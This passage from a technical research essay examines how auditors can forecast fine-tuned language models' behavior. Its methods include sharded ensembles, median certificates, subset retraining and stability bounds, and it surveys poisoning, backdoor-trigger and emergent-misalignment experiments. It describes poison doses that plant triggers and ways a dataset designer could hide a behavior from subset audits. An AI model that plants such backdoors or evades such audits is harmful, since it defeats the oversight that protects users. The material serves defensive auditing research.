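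This is encouraging, but there are only three comparisons, with 80 responses for each rate, and the uncertainty range for the pooled model in the last row is 29 to 58 percent. Each separate model was trained on a full set of about 7,000 medical examples, and models trained on the same kind of advice differed only in their random seed. So the experiment tests whether an average can predict the effect of mixing data, but it does not test the effect of the size gap between small shards and a full dataset.

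In another experiment, Narang and colleagues did use disjoint shards, five with harmful medical advice and one with sound advice. The pooled model gave bad advice in 28 of 320 responses, compared with 5 under the unanimous rule.

An auditor who can change the training procedure can also deploy a model that imitates the ensemble. For each unanimous ensemble in the table, Narang and colleagues trained a new model on 4,096 of the ensemble's responses. The three new models gave bad advice in 4, 3 and 2 of 80 responses, compared with 3, 4 and 3 for the ensembles. In the experiment with disjoint shards, the imitation was less close, with 12 bad responses in 320 compared with 5 for the ensemble. A certificate for the ensemble would extend to the new model only if it covered every token of every response used in training and the new training run were repeatable. Current stability certificates cover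 only the first few tokens.

### Certifying a rate with the median

A behavior rate is a number, so it has no winning class to certify. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) solves this by taking the median of the shard models' outputs. For any threshold ξ, each output counts as a vote for either "at most ξ" or "above ξ", and the median falls on the side with the majority, so the certificate for votes applies.

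Let T be an odd number of shard models, and suppose that n of them give a value of at most ξ. The median stays at or below ξ as long as the number of inserted or deleted training examples does not exceed

R = n − (T + 1)/2.

The median is at most ξ when at least (T + 1)/2 of the values are at most ξ. Each changed example affects one shard, so it can raise at most one value above ξ. The median therefore stays at or below ξ after up to R changes. A lower limit works the same way with the inequalities reversed. Like the other exact certificates, this one requires repeatable training, and for a behavior rate it also requires repeatable sampling of responses.

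A poster by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) illustrates the method with five models that predict the price of a house as $22,000, $31,000, $40,000, $52,000 and $61,000. The median is $40,000. Four predictions are below a threshold of $55,000, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. If an attacker replaces the lowest prediction with an enormous one, the median rises only to $52,000. A second replacement would raise it to $61,000.

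As with EnsembleCert, the radius grows if corrupting a model takes more than one example. Suppose the four models below the threshold need at least 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes, respectively, before their predictions exceed it. The attacker has to corrupt two of them, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so the radius is 6.

With 21 shard models, the median behavior rate is the 11th in sorted order. Three changed examples can corrupt at most three models, so the median stays between the original 8th and 14th values. If the rates run from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.02, the median is 0.30 and stays between 0.24 and 0.36. The average is also 0.30, but three corrupted models could lower it to 0.23 or raise it to 0.43.

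Hammoudeh and Lowd prefer the median because a single corrupted value can move an average arbitrarily far. This concern is weaker for behavior rates, which lie between 0 and 1. With 500 shards, three changes move the average rate by less than one percentage point.

The median also has the same weakness as a vote in forecasting. If ten of 21 shard models always show a behavior and the other 11 never do, the median rate is 0 and the average is 0.48. In the medical experiment of Narang and colleagues, the medians of the four separate rates are 5.0, 27.5 and 51.9 percent, while the pooled models reached 21.3, 23.8 and 42.5 percent. The averages were closer to the pooled rates than the medians in two of the three cases and only slightly worse in the other. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is a possible compromise. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered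 Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prove limits on the scores of classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. But trimming also discards the few shard models in which a rare behavior has appeared, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to see.

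## Turning retraining on subsets into a forecast

To forecast training outcomes, an auditor can train models on random subsets of the designer's data and report how each one behaves, without combining them by vote. The result comes with a guarantee that holds for any dataset, but the guarantee covers the average model trained on a subset, while the auditor wants to know about the model trained on all the data. Closing this gap requires an assumption about training, a different system to deploy, or a nearly complete training run.

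### The procedure

The auditor first publishes the training procedure, the test prompts, the subset size s and the number of subset models M. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. The designer submits a dataset of N examples and commits to it, for instance by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The auditor draws M random subsets of s different examples each, independently of one another, and keeps them secret until the forecast is finished.
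3. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the starting model on each subset.
4. The auditor measures each model's behavior rate on the test prompts.
5. The auditor reports the average of the M rates as the forecast, together with the individual rates.

The published procedure has to specify how to scale training down for subsets. With three passes through the data and batches of 32, training takes about 940 updates on a dataset of 10,000 examples and about 470 on a subset of 5,000. The auditor can keep the number of passes fixed, so the subset models get fewer updates, or keep the number of updates fixed, so they train on each example more often. The sampling guarantee holds either way, but the forecasts may differ.

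### Why the forecast keeps minority results

Suppose a model shows a behavior only if it trains on all four of a particular set of examples. A random half of the dataset has about a 1/16 chance of containing all four, so about six of 100 models trained on such halves will show the behavior. A vote, a median or a trimmed mean across the 100 models would hide those six, but a model trained on the full dataset trains on all four examples and shows the behavior every time.

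Hiding the six exceptions suits a defense, but they are a forecaster's only warning. The average rate across the subset models is a weak warning by itself, because it would be 0.06 both in this case and if every subset model showed the behavior on 6 percent of prompts. The individual rates distinguish the two cases. A few models with very high rates suggest that the behavior depends on a combination of examples that few subsets contain but the full dataset does.

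The exceptions can also help find the cause. All six subsets contain the four responsible examples, and any other example has a 1 in 64 chance of being in all six. In a dataset of 10,000, the six subsets therefore have only about 160 examples in common, including those four.

### What the auditor can prove about any dataset

Let μ_s be the average behavior rate over all possible subsets of size s and over the randomness in training. The M measured rates are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have expected value μ_s, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, as it did for bagging. With 100 models and 95 percent confidence, the average of the measured rates is within about 0.14 of μ_s. If that average is 0.20, the auditor can state at the same confidence level that μ_s lies between 0.06 and 0.34.

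There is also a guarantee for the individual rates. If none of the 100 models has a rate above a threshold chosen in advance, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 3 percent of all subsets of that size would produce a model above it.

These statements need no assumption about the data, because the only randomness the proof uses comes from the random choice of subsets. Similarly, a pollster who picks voters at random needs no theory of how opinions form. The number of 5,000-example subsets of a 10,000-example dataset has about 3,000 digits, but 100 random draws still give a margin of 0.14, however the designer arranged the examples. Most of learning theory instead assumes that the examples themselves are random draws from some distribution, and a designer has no reason to choose them that way.

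The comparison with polling fails in one respect, because the behavior of a model trained on all the examples is not the average behavior of models trained on smaller subsets.

### The size gap

Let μ_N be the expected behavior rate of the full-data model, averaged over training runs. The size gap is μ_N − μ_s. The error of the forecast F then has three parts:

F − b(A(D)) = (F − μ_s) + (μ_s − μ_N) + (μ_N − b(A(D))).

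The first part is the sampling error, which shrinks as the auditor trains more subset models. The second is the size gap with its sign reversed, which stays the same however many models of size s the auditor trains. The third is the variation between training runs on the full dataset.

The forecast's error can be as large as possible. Suppose that all 10,000 examples teach the same behavior, and that it appears only after a model has trained on at least 6,000 of them. Every model trained on 5,000 has a behavior rate of zero, so the forecast is zero. The sampling guarantee is correct, since μ_s is zero, but the full-data model shows the behavior on every prompt. If the threshold were 10,000, even a model trained on all but one of the examples would not show the behavior.

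No method that relies only on the results of smaller training runs can guarantee an accurate forecast. Two training procedures could give identical results on every dataset with fewer than N examples, yet on the designer's full dataset, one could produce a behavior rate of 0 and the other a rate of 1. An auditor who has seen only smaller runs can't tell the two apart. No forecast is within 0.4 of both outcomes, so for at least one of the procedures, the forecast will be off by more than 0.4 at least half the time. A better guarantee requires knowledge of how the training procedure works, or measurements of how abruptly real models change as they get more data.

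### A bound from stability

Suppose the auditor knows that the average rate changes by at most β whenever the subsets grow by one example. Getting from s examples to N takes N − s such steps, so

|μ_N − μ_s| ≤ β(N − s).

The table works this out for N = 10,000.

| Subset size | Largest gap if β = 0.0001 | Largest gap if β = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

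With β = 0.00001 and 100 models trained on half-size subsets, the margin is about 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, plus the variation between full-size runs.

The smaller value of β is a strong assumption. If 10,000 examples move the behavior rate steadily from 0 to 1, each contributes 0.0001, and the gap at half size is 0.5. If β is 0.00001 at every size, the whole dataset can move the average rate by at most 0.1. The bound is therefore useful at half size only when the second half of the data has little effect on the behavior, which is close to what the auditor was trying to find out.

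The assumption is a form of algorithmic stability, which *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) used to bound the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A training procedure has error stability β if removing any one example from any dataset changes the expected loss by at most β. If the loss is 1 when the model shows the behavior on a prompt and 0 otherwise, the expected loss on a random prompt from the test set is the behavior rate. Removing a random example from a random subset of m + 1 examples leaves a random subset of m, so error stability β implies that the average rate changes by at most β when the subset size changes by one.

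The forecast needs only a limit on the average change, which is weaker than a limit on the change from every removal. With repeatable training and 100 test prompts, a single model's rate can change only in steps of 0.01, so if no removal could change it by more than 0.00001, no removal could change it at all. The average change can still be that small if nearly all removals have no effect. Bousquet and Elisseeff faced the same problem with uniform stability, which limits the change on every input to at most β. For yes-or-no outcomes and deterministic training, β can only be 0 or 1, so they use numerical scores instead. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a version for randomized training that compares expected losses. A yes-or-no outcome then becomes a probability, which can change by a small amount.

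Bousquet and Elisseeff call a procedure stable if β falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If β = c/m, with c constant, adding up the steps from s to N gives a gap of at most about c · ln(N/s). For half-size subsets, this bound is 0.69c, whatever the size of the full dataset. To guarantee a gap below 0.05, c must be below about 0.07 for half-size subsets, or below about 0.47 for subsets with 90 percent of the data.

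Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a value of c for procedures that minimize the average loss plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the complexity of the learned function. The loss must be convex, and c equals σ²κ²/(2λ), where σ limits how steeply the loss can change and κ limits the scale of the inputs. If σ, κ and λ are all 1, c is 0.5 and the bound on the gap in average loss at half size is 0.35. Raising λ to 7 would reduce the bound to 0.05, but such a heavy penalty would severely limit how much the model can learn. They note that a stable procedure must make a significant number of errors on its training data. Fine-tuning a large language model does not meet the conditions of the theorem.

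For one very simple learner, the nearest-neighbor classifier, we can bound the size gap for every dataset. This classifier answers each prompt by copying the answer from the most similar training example. A random subset contains that example with probability s/N, and if it does, the answer is the same as with the full dataset. The size gap is therefore at most 1 − s/N, which is 0.5 for half-size subsets and 0.05 for subsets with 95 percent of the data. The proof works because each answer depends on a single example. If an answer depended on 20 examples, a subset with 95 percent of the data would contain all of them only about 36 percent of the time.

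### Why testing for stability costs too much

An auditor who can't prove a value of β could try to measure it by training with and without particular examples, but Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved limits on tests that run a training procedure without analyzing how it works. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended these limits to data of any kind and accounted for limits on computation.

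In their definition, a procedure is stable if dropping one random example changes a prediction by more than a set amount with probability at most δ. A valid test may certify an unstable procedure at most, say, 5 percent of the time, whatever the procedure and the data. Luo and Barber prove that the chance of certifying a procedure that never changes its predictions is then at most

0.05 · (1/(1 − δ))^K,

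where K is the number of full-size training runs that the test can afford. For δ = 0.01, a 90 percent chance of success takes at least 288 runs. To guarantee β = 0.00001 in this way, the auditor would need δ = 0.00001 and about 289,000 runs. A single run on the designer's full dataset would be more informative.

Their theorem concerns data from an unknown distribution, whereas the auditor has the designer's whole dataset. The limit above still applies, because it holds no matter how much data the tester has. Overcoming that limit requires either an analysis of the training procedure or an assumption about it.

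### Deploying the subset models

The developer could avoid the size gap by deploying the subset models. If each conversation goes to one of the M models at random, the deployed system's behavior rate is the average that the auditor has already measured. This replaces the forecast with a test, since the deployed models exist before the auditor reports anything. A system in which the models vote could have a different behavior rate, but the auditor could test that directly too.

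Averaging over subsets also limits the influence of single examples, which is useful if someone might alter the data later. As with bagging, if outputs lie between 0 and 1, removing one example changes their average by at most s/N, which is 0.5 when each subset contains half the data. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that no smaller limit holds for every learner, because a learner might output 1 exactly when a certain example is in its training set.

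For most examples, the limit is far lower. Soloff and colleagues prove that the share δ of examples whose removal changes the average output on a given prompt by more than ε satisfies

δε² ≤ (1/(4(N − 1))) · s/(N − s).

With N = 10,000 and s = 5,000, at least 95 percent of the examples can each change the output by no more than about 0.022, whatever the dataset or prompt. The remaining 5 percent could change it much more, and a designer would know which examples those are. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the analysis from one removed example to several.

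The drawback is that every deployed model is trained on only part of the data. A developer who ordered 10,000 examples because 5,000 were not enough would get models that perform worse than one trained on all 10,000.

### Extrapolating from several subset sizes

We can also train on subsets of several sizes and extend the trend to N. Suppose the starting model has a behavior rate of 0, subsets of 2,500 examples give an average of 0.10, and subsets of 5,000 give 0.20. If the rate rises by the same amount with each added example, it will reach 0.40 at 10,000. If it rises by the same amount each time the number of examples doubles, it will reach 0.30. Both curves fit the two subset averages exactly, and so would a curve with a threshold at 6,000 examples.

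An assumption about how examples combine can determine the shape of the curve. If the behavior rate equals the starting model's rate plus a separate contribution from each example, the average rate is linear in the subset size s, because a random subset contains each example with probability s/N. The forecast from half-size subsets is then twice their average rate minus the starting rate. If pairs of examples can also have a joint effect, the curve is quadratic, because a subset contains a given pair with probability s(s − 1)/(N(N − 1)). In general, if the largest groups with a joint effect have j members, the curve is a polynomial of degree j, and the auditor needs the starting model and j subset sizes to determine it.

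But extrapolation magnifies the sampling error. With 100 models at each size and a precisely known starting rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins at 95 percent confidence:

| Assumption | Forecast for the full-data model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | μ at N/2 | 0.14 |
| Separate contributions | 2 × (μ at N/2) − starting rate | 0.27 |
| Contributions from pairs as well | 6 × (μ at N/2) − 8 × (μ at N/4) + 3 × starting rate | 1.36 |

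The last margin is wider than the whole range of possible rates. The auditor could narrow it by training many more models, but the four-example behavior described earlier would still violate the assumption. With one group of four examples, the true curve rises with the fourth power of s/N. The average would be about 0.004 at a quarter of the data and 0.06 at half, and the quadratic formula would forecast a rate of about 0.34 at the full data, where the true rate is 1.

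### Training on nearly all the data

The bound β(N − s) is small when s is close to N. With β = 0.0001, a model trained on 9,900 of 10,000 examples has an expected rate within 0.01 of the full-data model's. Larger subsets are also more likely to contain all the examples in a given combination. A random 99 percent of the data contains a given group of four examples 96 percent of the time, and a given group of 20 about 82 percent of the time.

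At this point the auditor is doing a trial run that costs almost as much as a full rehearsal and needs the same isolation. The auditor has little reason to stop at 99 percent, since a trial on the full dataset has no size gap. Only the variation between runs remains, and the developer can remove that by deploying the trial model itself.

Smaller subsets are still useful as a first stage. If the behavior appears in models trained on a tenth or half of the data, the auditor can stop before anyone trains a model on the whole dataset.

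### A designer who knows the method

The sampling guarantee requires the designer to commit to the dataset before the auditor draws the subsets. For the behavior that depends on four examples, 100 fresh draws of half the data have about a 99.8 percent chance of producing at least one subset that contains all four. If the designer knew the subsets in advance, it could put the four examples in positions that no subset includes together, and every subset model would look harmless.

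A learner's random choices do not always have to be secret. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study learners that face an attacker who can alter part of the training data. For every learner that keeps its random choices secret, they construct one that does equally well even when the attacker sees its choices. Their proof requires the source of the original examples to be fixed before the learner makes those choices, so it does not cover a designer who writes the entire dataset after seeing the auditor's subsets.

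Cryptography can enforce the order of moves and show that the final run used the dataset the auditor examined. In the protocol of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer first commits to every example and to the starting state. A sampler then draws the training batches in a way that others can check, either from a public seed or through proofs that each batch came from the committed data. Further proofs cover each training step, and the trainer combines them into one proof that connects the dataset to the final model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents related checks, including a way for a trainer to commit to a random seed in advance.

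Repeated submissions remain a problem. Because the draws are independent, 50 forecasts that each have a 1 percent failure probability have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of including at least one large sampling error. Besides making a fresh forecast for the final dataset, the auditor can limit the number of submissions and divide the failure probability among them. With 100 subset models, reducing the failure probability per submission from 1 percent to 0.02 percent widens the margin only from 0.16 to 0.21, and all 50 forecasts are then correct to within that margin with at least 99 percent probability.

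The designer could also exploit the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory assumes that order makes no difference, but in fine-tuning the last examples can affect the model more than the first. If the training procedure follows the order of the file, a designer can decide what comes last in the final run. The auditor can prevent this by publishing a procedure that randomly shuffles the data for both the subset models and the final run. The auditor should also limit the length of each example. Otherwise a designer could pack hundreds of lessons into one example, and each subset would contain either all of them or none.

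These precautions protect the sampling guarantee but don't address the size gap. A designer with enough computing power could train its own models to look for a dataset whose subsets all seem harmless. The auditor would not catch such a dataset, however late or secretly it drew the subsets.

### Limits on learning from corrupted data

Theoretical work on poisoning shows how much partitioning and secret random choices can achieve. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows which input the learner will be tested on and can replace a share η of the training examples. The learner chooses from a class of yes-or-no functions. The difficulty of its task depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

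If some function in the class is always right, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Hanneke and colleagues achieve this rate by splitting the n training examples into about 7ηn shards, training a model on each, and having the models vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, the attacker can replace 100 examples, and there are 700 shards of about 143 examples each. The attacker can alter at most a seventh of the shards, so the vote is wrong only if many of the models trained on unaltered shards are wrong too.

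They also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor, even if the attacker can't see the learner's random choices. The result fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues, because learning such a class takes on the order of d examples and the guarantee disappears once the poisoned share reaches the order of 1/d.

Random choices matter more when no function in the class is always right. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best function in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomized learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of the best function's, and that no learner can do much better in the worst case. If dη is 0.01, the attacker can raise the error rate by on the order of 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point when a perfect function exists.

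When a designer writes the whole dataset, η is 1 and these guarantees rule nothing out. A sound forecast may still be possible, because the auditor only has to predict what the trained model will do, not get correct answers from corrupt data.

### Triggers that no test prompt contains

Like any sound forecast, this one covers only the test prompts. Adding more real prompts helps detect a hidden trigger only if the trigger occurs in ordinary use. If one real prompt in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of not including it. If the trigger is a phrase that users never type by accident, sampling real prompts won't find it.

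The alternative is to watch for triggers after deployment. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

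A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with a probability of about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in the second term, where d is again the VC dimension. The method resembles retraining on subsets. The defender collects the suspicious function's answers on fewer than about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Such a small sample usually misses every input on which the attacker changed the answer, so the new function tends to agree with the original. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspicious function's answer.

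This suggests another use for the auditor's subset models. When their vote misses the trigger's effect, it is a wrong forecast of the full-data model, but its disagreement with the deployed model is a warning sign. A developer could keep the subset models and flag prompts on which the deployed model answers very differently. Some flags would be false alarms, because the full-data model should also have learned useful things that the subset models did not. The check would fail if the subset models had also learned to respond to the trigger.

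This is far from a guarantee, partly because the defense works only when the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the original function could make the original and altered functions look equally ordinary, and no defender could do better than guessing. A designer who writes training data also chooses its own trigger. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about models that learn by themselves to behave well only during training. Resampling may succeed in their game because it avoids a randomly chosen trigger, and nothing ensures that it would avoid one that arose another way.

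The general voting strategy takes exponential time, so the second result concerns defenders with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on widely used cryptographic assumptions, including that programs can be scrambled so that any two with the same behavior look alike. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their particular construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to read in a looser sense.

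The auditor has one advantage over the defender in this game, who sees only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with access to the whole training process, including the dataset, may have enough information to detect a trigger despite any scrambling. In their construction, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily find the trigger. They propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was built.

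## How behavior changes with the amount of data

No existing proof limits the size gap for a language model, but experiments can show how the gap tends to behave. Most of the evidence comes from poisoning research, where researchers train models on mixtures of altered and clean examples and vary the amount of each. Some behaviors depend on the number of altered examples, some on their share of the dataset, and some on which other examples accompany them. A random tenth of a dataset contains about a tenth of the altered examples, but they make up roughly the same share of the data. A model trained on that tenth may therefore clearly show one behavior that the full dataset would produce and no sign of another.

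### When the number of altered examples matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The trigger did not work with 100 documents. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

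A random tenth of such a dataset contains about 25 of the 250 documents, and almost always between 11 and 39. That is well below 100, a dose that failed, so models trained on these subsets would show no effect and the forecast would be zero. Training more of them would not help, because the chance that a random tenth contains even 100 of the documents is negligible. A random half contains about 125, but Souly and colleagues tested no dose between 100, which failed, and 250, which worked.

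Extra clean text gives little protection against a backdoor attack because it never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of a normal response to it. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which larger datasets tolerate more poison, is therefore no reason to think that adding clean text will prevent the attack.

Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, it took 50 to 90 altered examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For a different behavior in Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted the formula

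success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of altered examples. With no altered examples the exponent is −1 and the rate is close to zero. As k grows, the exponent approaches zero and the rate approaches 0.86, almost regardless of n.

Souly and colleagues do not apply the formula to subsets, but doing so is simple. The table shows the results for a dataset of 10,000 examples, 50 of them altered, assuming each random subset contains the average number of altered examples for its size.

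| Part of the dataset | Examples | Altered examples | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 86% |
| Half | 5,000 | 25 | 71% |
| A fifth | 2,000 | 10 | 16% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 5 | 3% |

Subsets half the size of the dataset would give a good warning and a slightly low forecast, while subsets a tenth of the size would give almost no warning. If 500 of the 10,000 examples were altered, even a random tenth would contain about 50, and the formula would again give 86 percent. Small subsets therefore reveal a behavior when the full dataset contains many times the examples needed to teach it, but miss it when the dataset contains barely enough. The exact figures are not very reliable, since Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The figures also apply only to prompts that contain the trigger.

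The effect of altered data can rise steeply at low doses. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted changes to instruction data, going from 10 to 20 altered examples in a training set of about 1,000 strengthened the effect in seven of eight settings. The effect rose from 4.8 to 28.6 percent in one setting and from 5.0 to 21.4 percent in another. An auditor who saw 4.8 percent with 10 examples and assumed that each example contributes separately would have forecast 9.6 percent with 20.

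The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, also affects how many altered examples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that, with 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. In principle, an auditor could raise the learning rate for the subset models to make up for the missing examples. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it could cause false alarms because the subset models would no longer follow the final run's procedure.

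### When their share matters

By contrast, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that the percentage of altered examples matters, not the count. They fine-tuned models to favor a subject such as the United Kingdom, using examples from which they had filtered out mentions of it. A mixture of 2,000 altered and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 altered and 6,000 clean examples.

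Saturation could also explain that comparison. If 2,000 altered examples already produce the full effect, doubling them would change nothing, whatever their share of the data. A run with 2,000 altered and 6,000 clean examples would distinguish between the two explanations.

Other evidence does suggest that the share of altered examples matters. In a further experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a dataset of half strongly altered and half clean examples had no effect, but replacing the clean half with weakly altered examples made it effective. A reader's comment on their post suggests that the clean examples counteract the altered ones because they show the model behaving normally in the situations the altered ones are meant to change. Clean text without a trigger can't counteract a response to that trigger, which may explain why Souly and colleagues got different results.

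*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides a cleaner test using emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow from training on narrowly harmful data. Epifano took a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, either deleted a quarter of the bad answers or replaced them with correct ones, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the result. Both datasets contain the same number of bad answers, but the corrected one has a lower share of them and produced less misalignment. Rewording the answers while keeping the bad advice did not clearly help, so the improvement seems to come from the correct content.

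The share of bad data needed to cause broad misalignment varies widely between kinds of data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were incorrect (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). With health advice, broad misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were subtly wrong, and the misalignment score reached 61.5 percent when all of them were. With computer code, mild misalignment appeared only once 75 percent of the answers were insecure, and the score was 17.7 percent when all of them were. Because the total was fixed, 25 percent always meant 1,500 examples, so these results can't show whether the share or the count was responsible.

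A random subset has about the same share of wrong answers as the full dataset. If a quarter of 6,000 answers are wrong, a random 600 will nearly always contain between 22 and 28 percent wrong answers. Models trained on these subsets would then show a behavior that depends only on that share, provided that 600 examples are enough to teach it. The OpenAI experiments did not vary the size of the dataset, so they don't show whether 600 would be enough.

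The activity of a model's internal features may be a more sensitive measure than its misalignment score. In GPT-4o, a feature called the "toxic persona" became more active when only 5 percent of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. An auditor could look for such a feature in models trained on subsets too small to cause misbehavior. However, the feature also became more active in models that were trained on all 6,000 examples and never misbehaved in the tests, so an increase can justify a closer look but isn't enough to forecast misbehavior.

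The order of training examples can matter more than the share or number of bad ones. After a model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 35 further training steps on correct code, with four examples per step, reduced misalignment from 17.7 to 0.1 percent. This gives the auditor a strong reason to insist on random shuffling.

### How dataset size affects broad misbehavior

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic. They varied the size of the dataset, along with the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and other settings. They compared how often each model gave unsafe or sycophantic answers on that topic and on topics absent from the training data.

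The two rates were closely related. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a rate of 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. For each pair of topics,

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic).

If the intercept were −0.5 and the slope 0.6, for example, rates of 10, 50 and 90 percent on the trained topic would correspond to 10, 31 and 61 percent on the new one. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved models along the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in each of the 14 topic pairs in their main comparison.

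An auditor could train models on subsets of several sizes and fit the line relating their behavior on the trained topic to their behavior elsewhere. If the same line holds for the full-data model, its behavior on the trained topic would be enough to predict its behavior elsewhere. The auditor would still have to forecast how far along the line the full dataset takes the model, but that means extrapolating only one rate from the subsets rather than many.

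The line should be fitted using the model and training procedure that the developer will use. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. For models trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, the slope was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the others. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, training only the last three layers instead of the first three lowered the slope from 0.63 to 0.37. The researchers who made the datasets were also not trying to break the pattern. Someone designing a dataset to break it could look for data that produces good behavior on every topic the auditor tests and bad behavior on another.

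### Harmless examples that add up

Training examples that look harmless individually can together change a model's behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer questions about birds using 208 now-obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, although no single bird name specifies how to discuss other subjects.

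In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, 90 examples containing a trigger were enough to create a persona. A model trained on these alone showed the persona even without the trigger, but when 3,000 ordinary examples were added, the persona appeared only with the trigger. Testing the 90 examples alone would therefore have overestimated how often the persona appears on ordinary prompts after training on the full mix.

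*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports similar effects with political opinions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers with a conservative slant, each factually defensible and acceptable to a moderation filter. The model then gave extreme answers to eight neutral questions about groups of people 28 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before fine-tuning. After training on 100 conversations about music in the voice of a conservative country music fan, the figure was 51 percent. The broader shift in opinions persisted when the researchers mixed in generic data.

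Nobody has published results for random halves of these datasets, but models trained on them would probably still show the shift. Every example leans the same way, so a random 100 of the 200 economics answers would still carry the slant. Even 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for dietary supplements were enough to lower the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59. Graham and colleagues also found that putting five training examples in the original model's prompt moved its opinions in the same direction as fine-tuning, but less far. An auditor could therefore get a rough idea of the direction before training any subset models.

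### Clean examples that strengthen a hidden behavior

Clarke and colleagues' own experiments show a less intuitive effect, in which a behavior appeared only after they added data generated without the instruction to produce it. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The original model never answered in German after training on these lists. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

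The table shows this and three similar experiments. All rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

| Behavior | Altered examples alone | Altered and clean examples together |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000: 0% | 5,000 + 100,000 clean: 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona from old bird names | 600: 8.1% | 600 + 20,000 clean: 71.9% |
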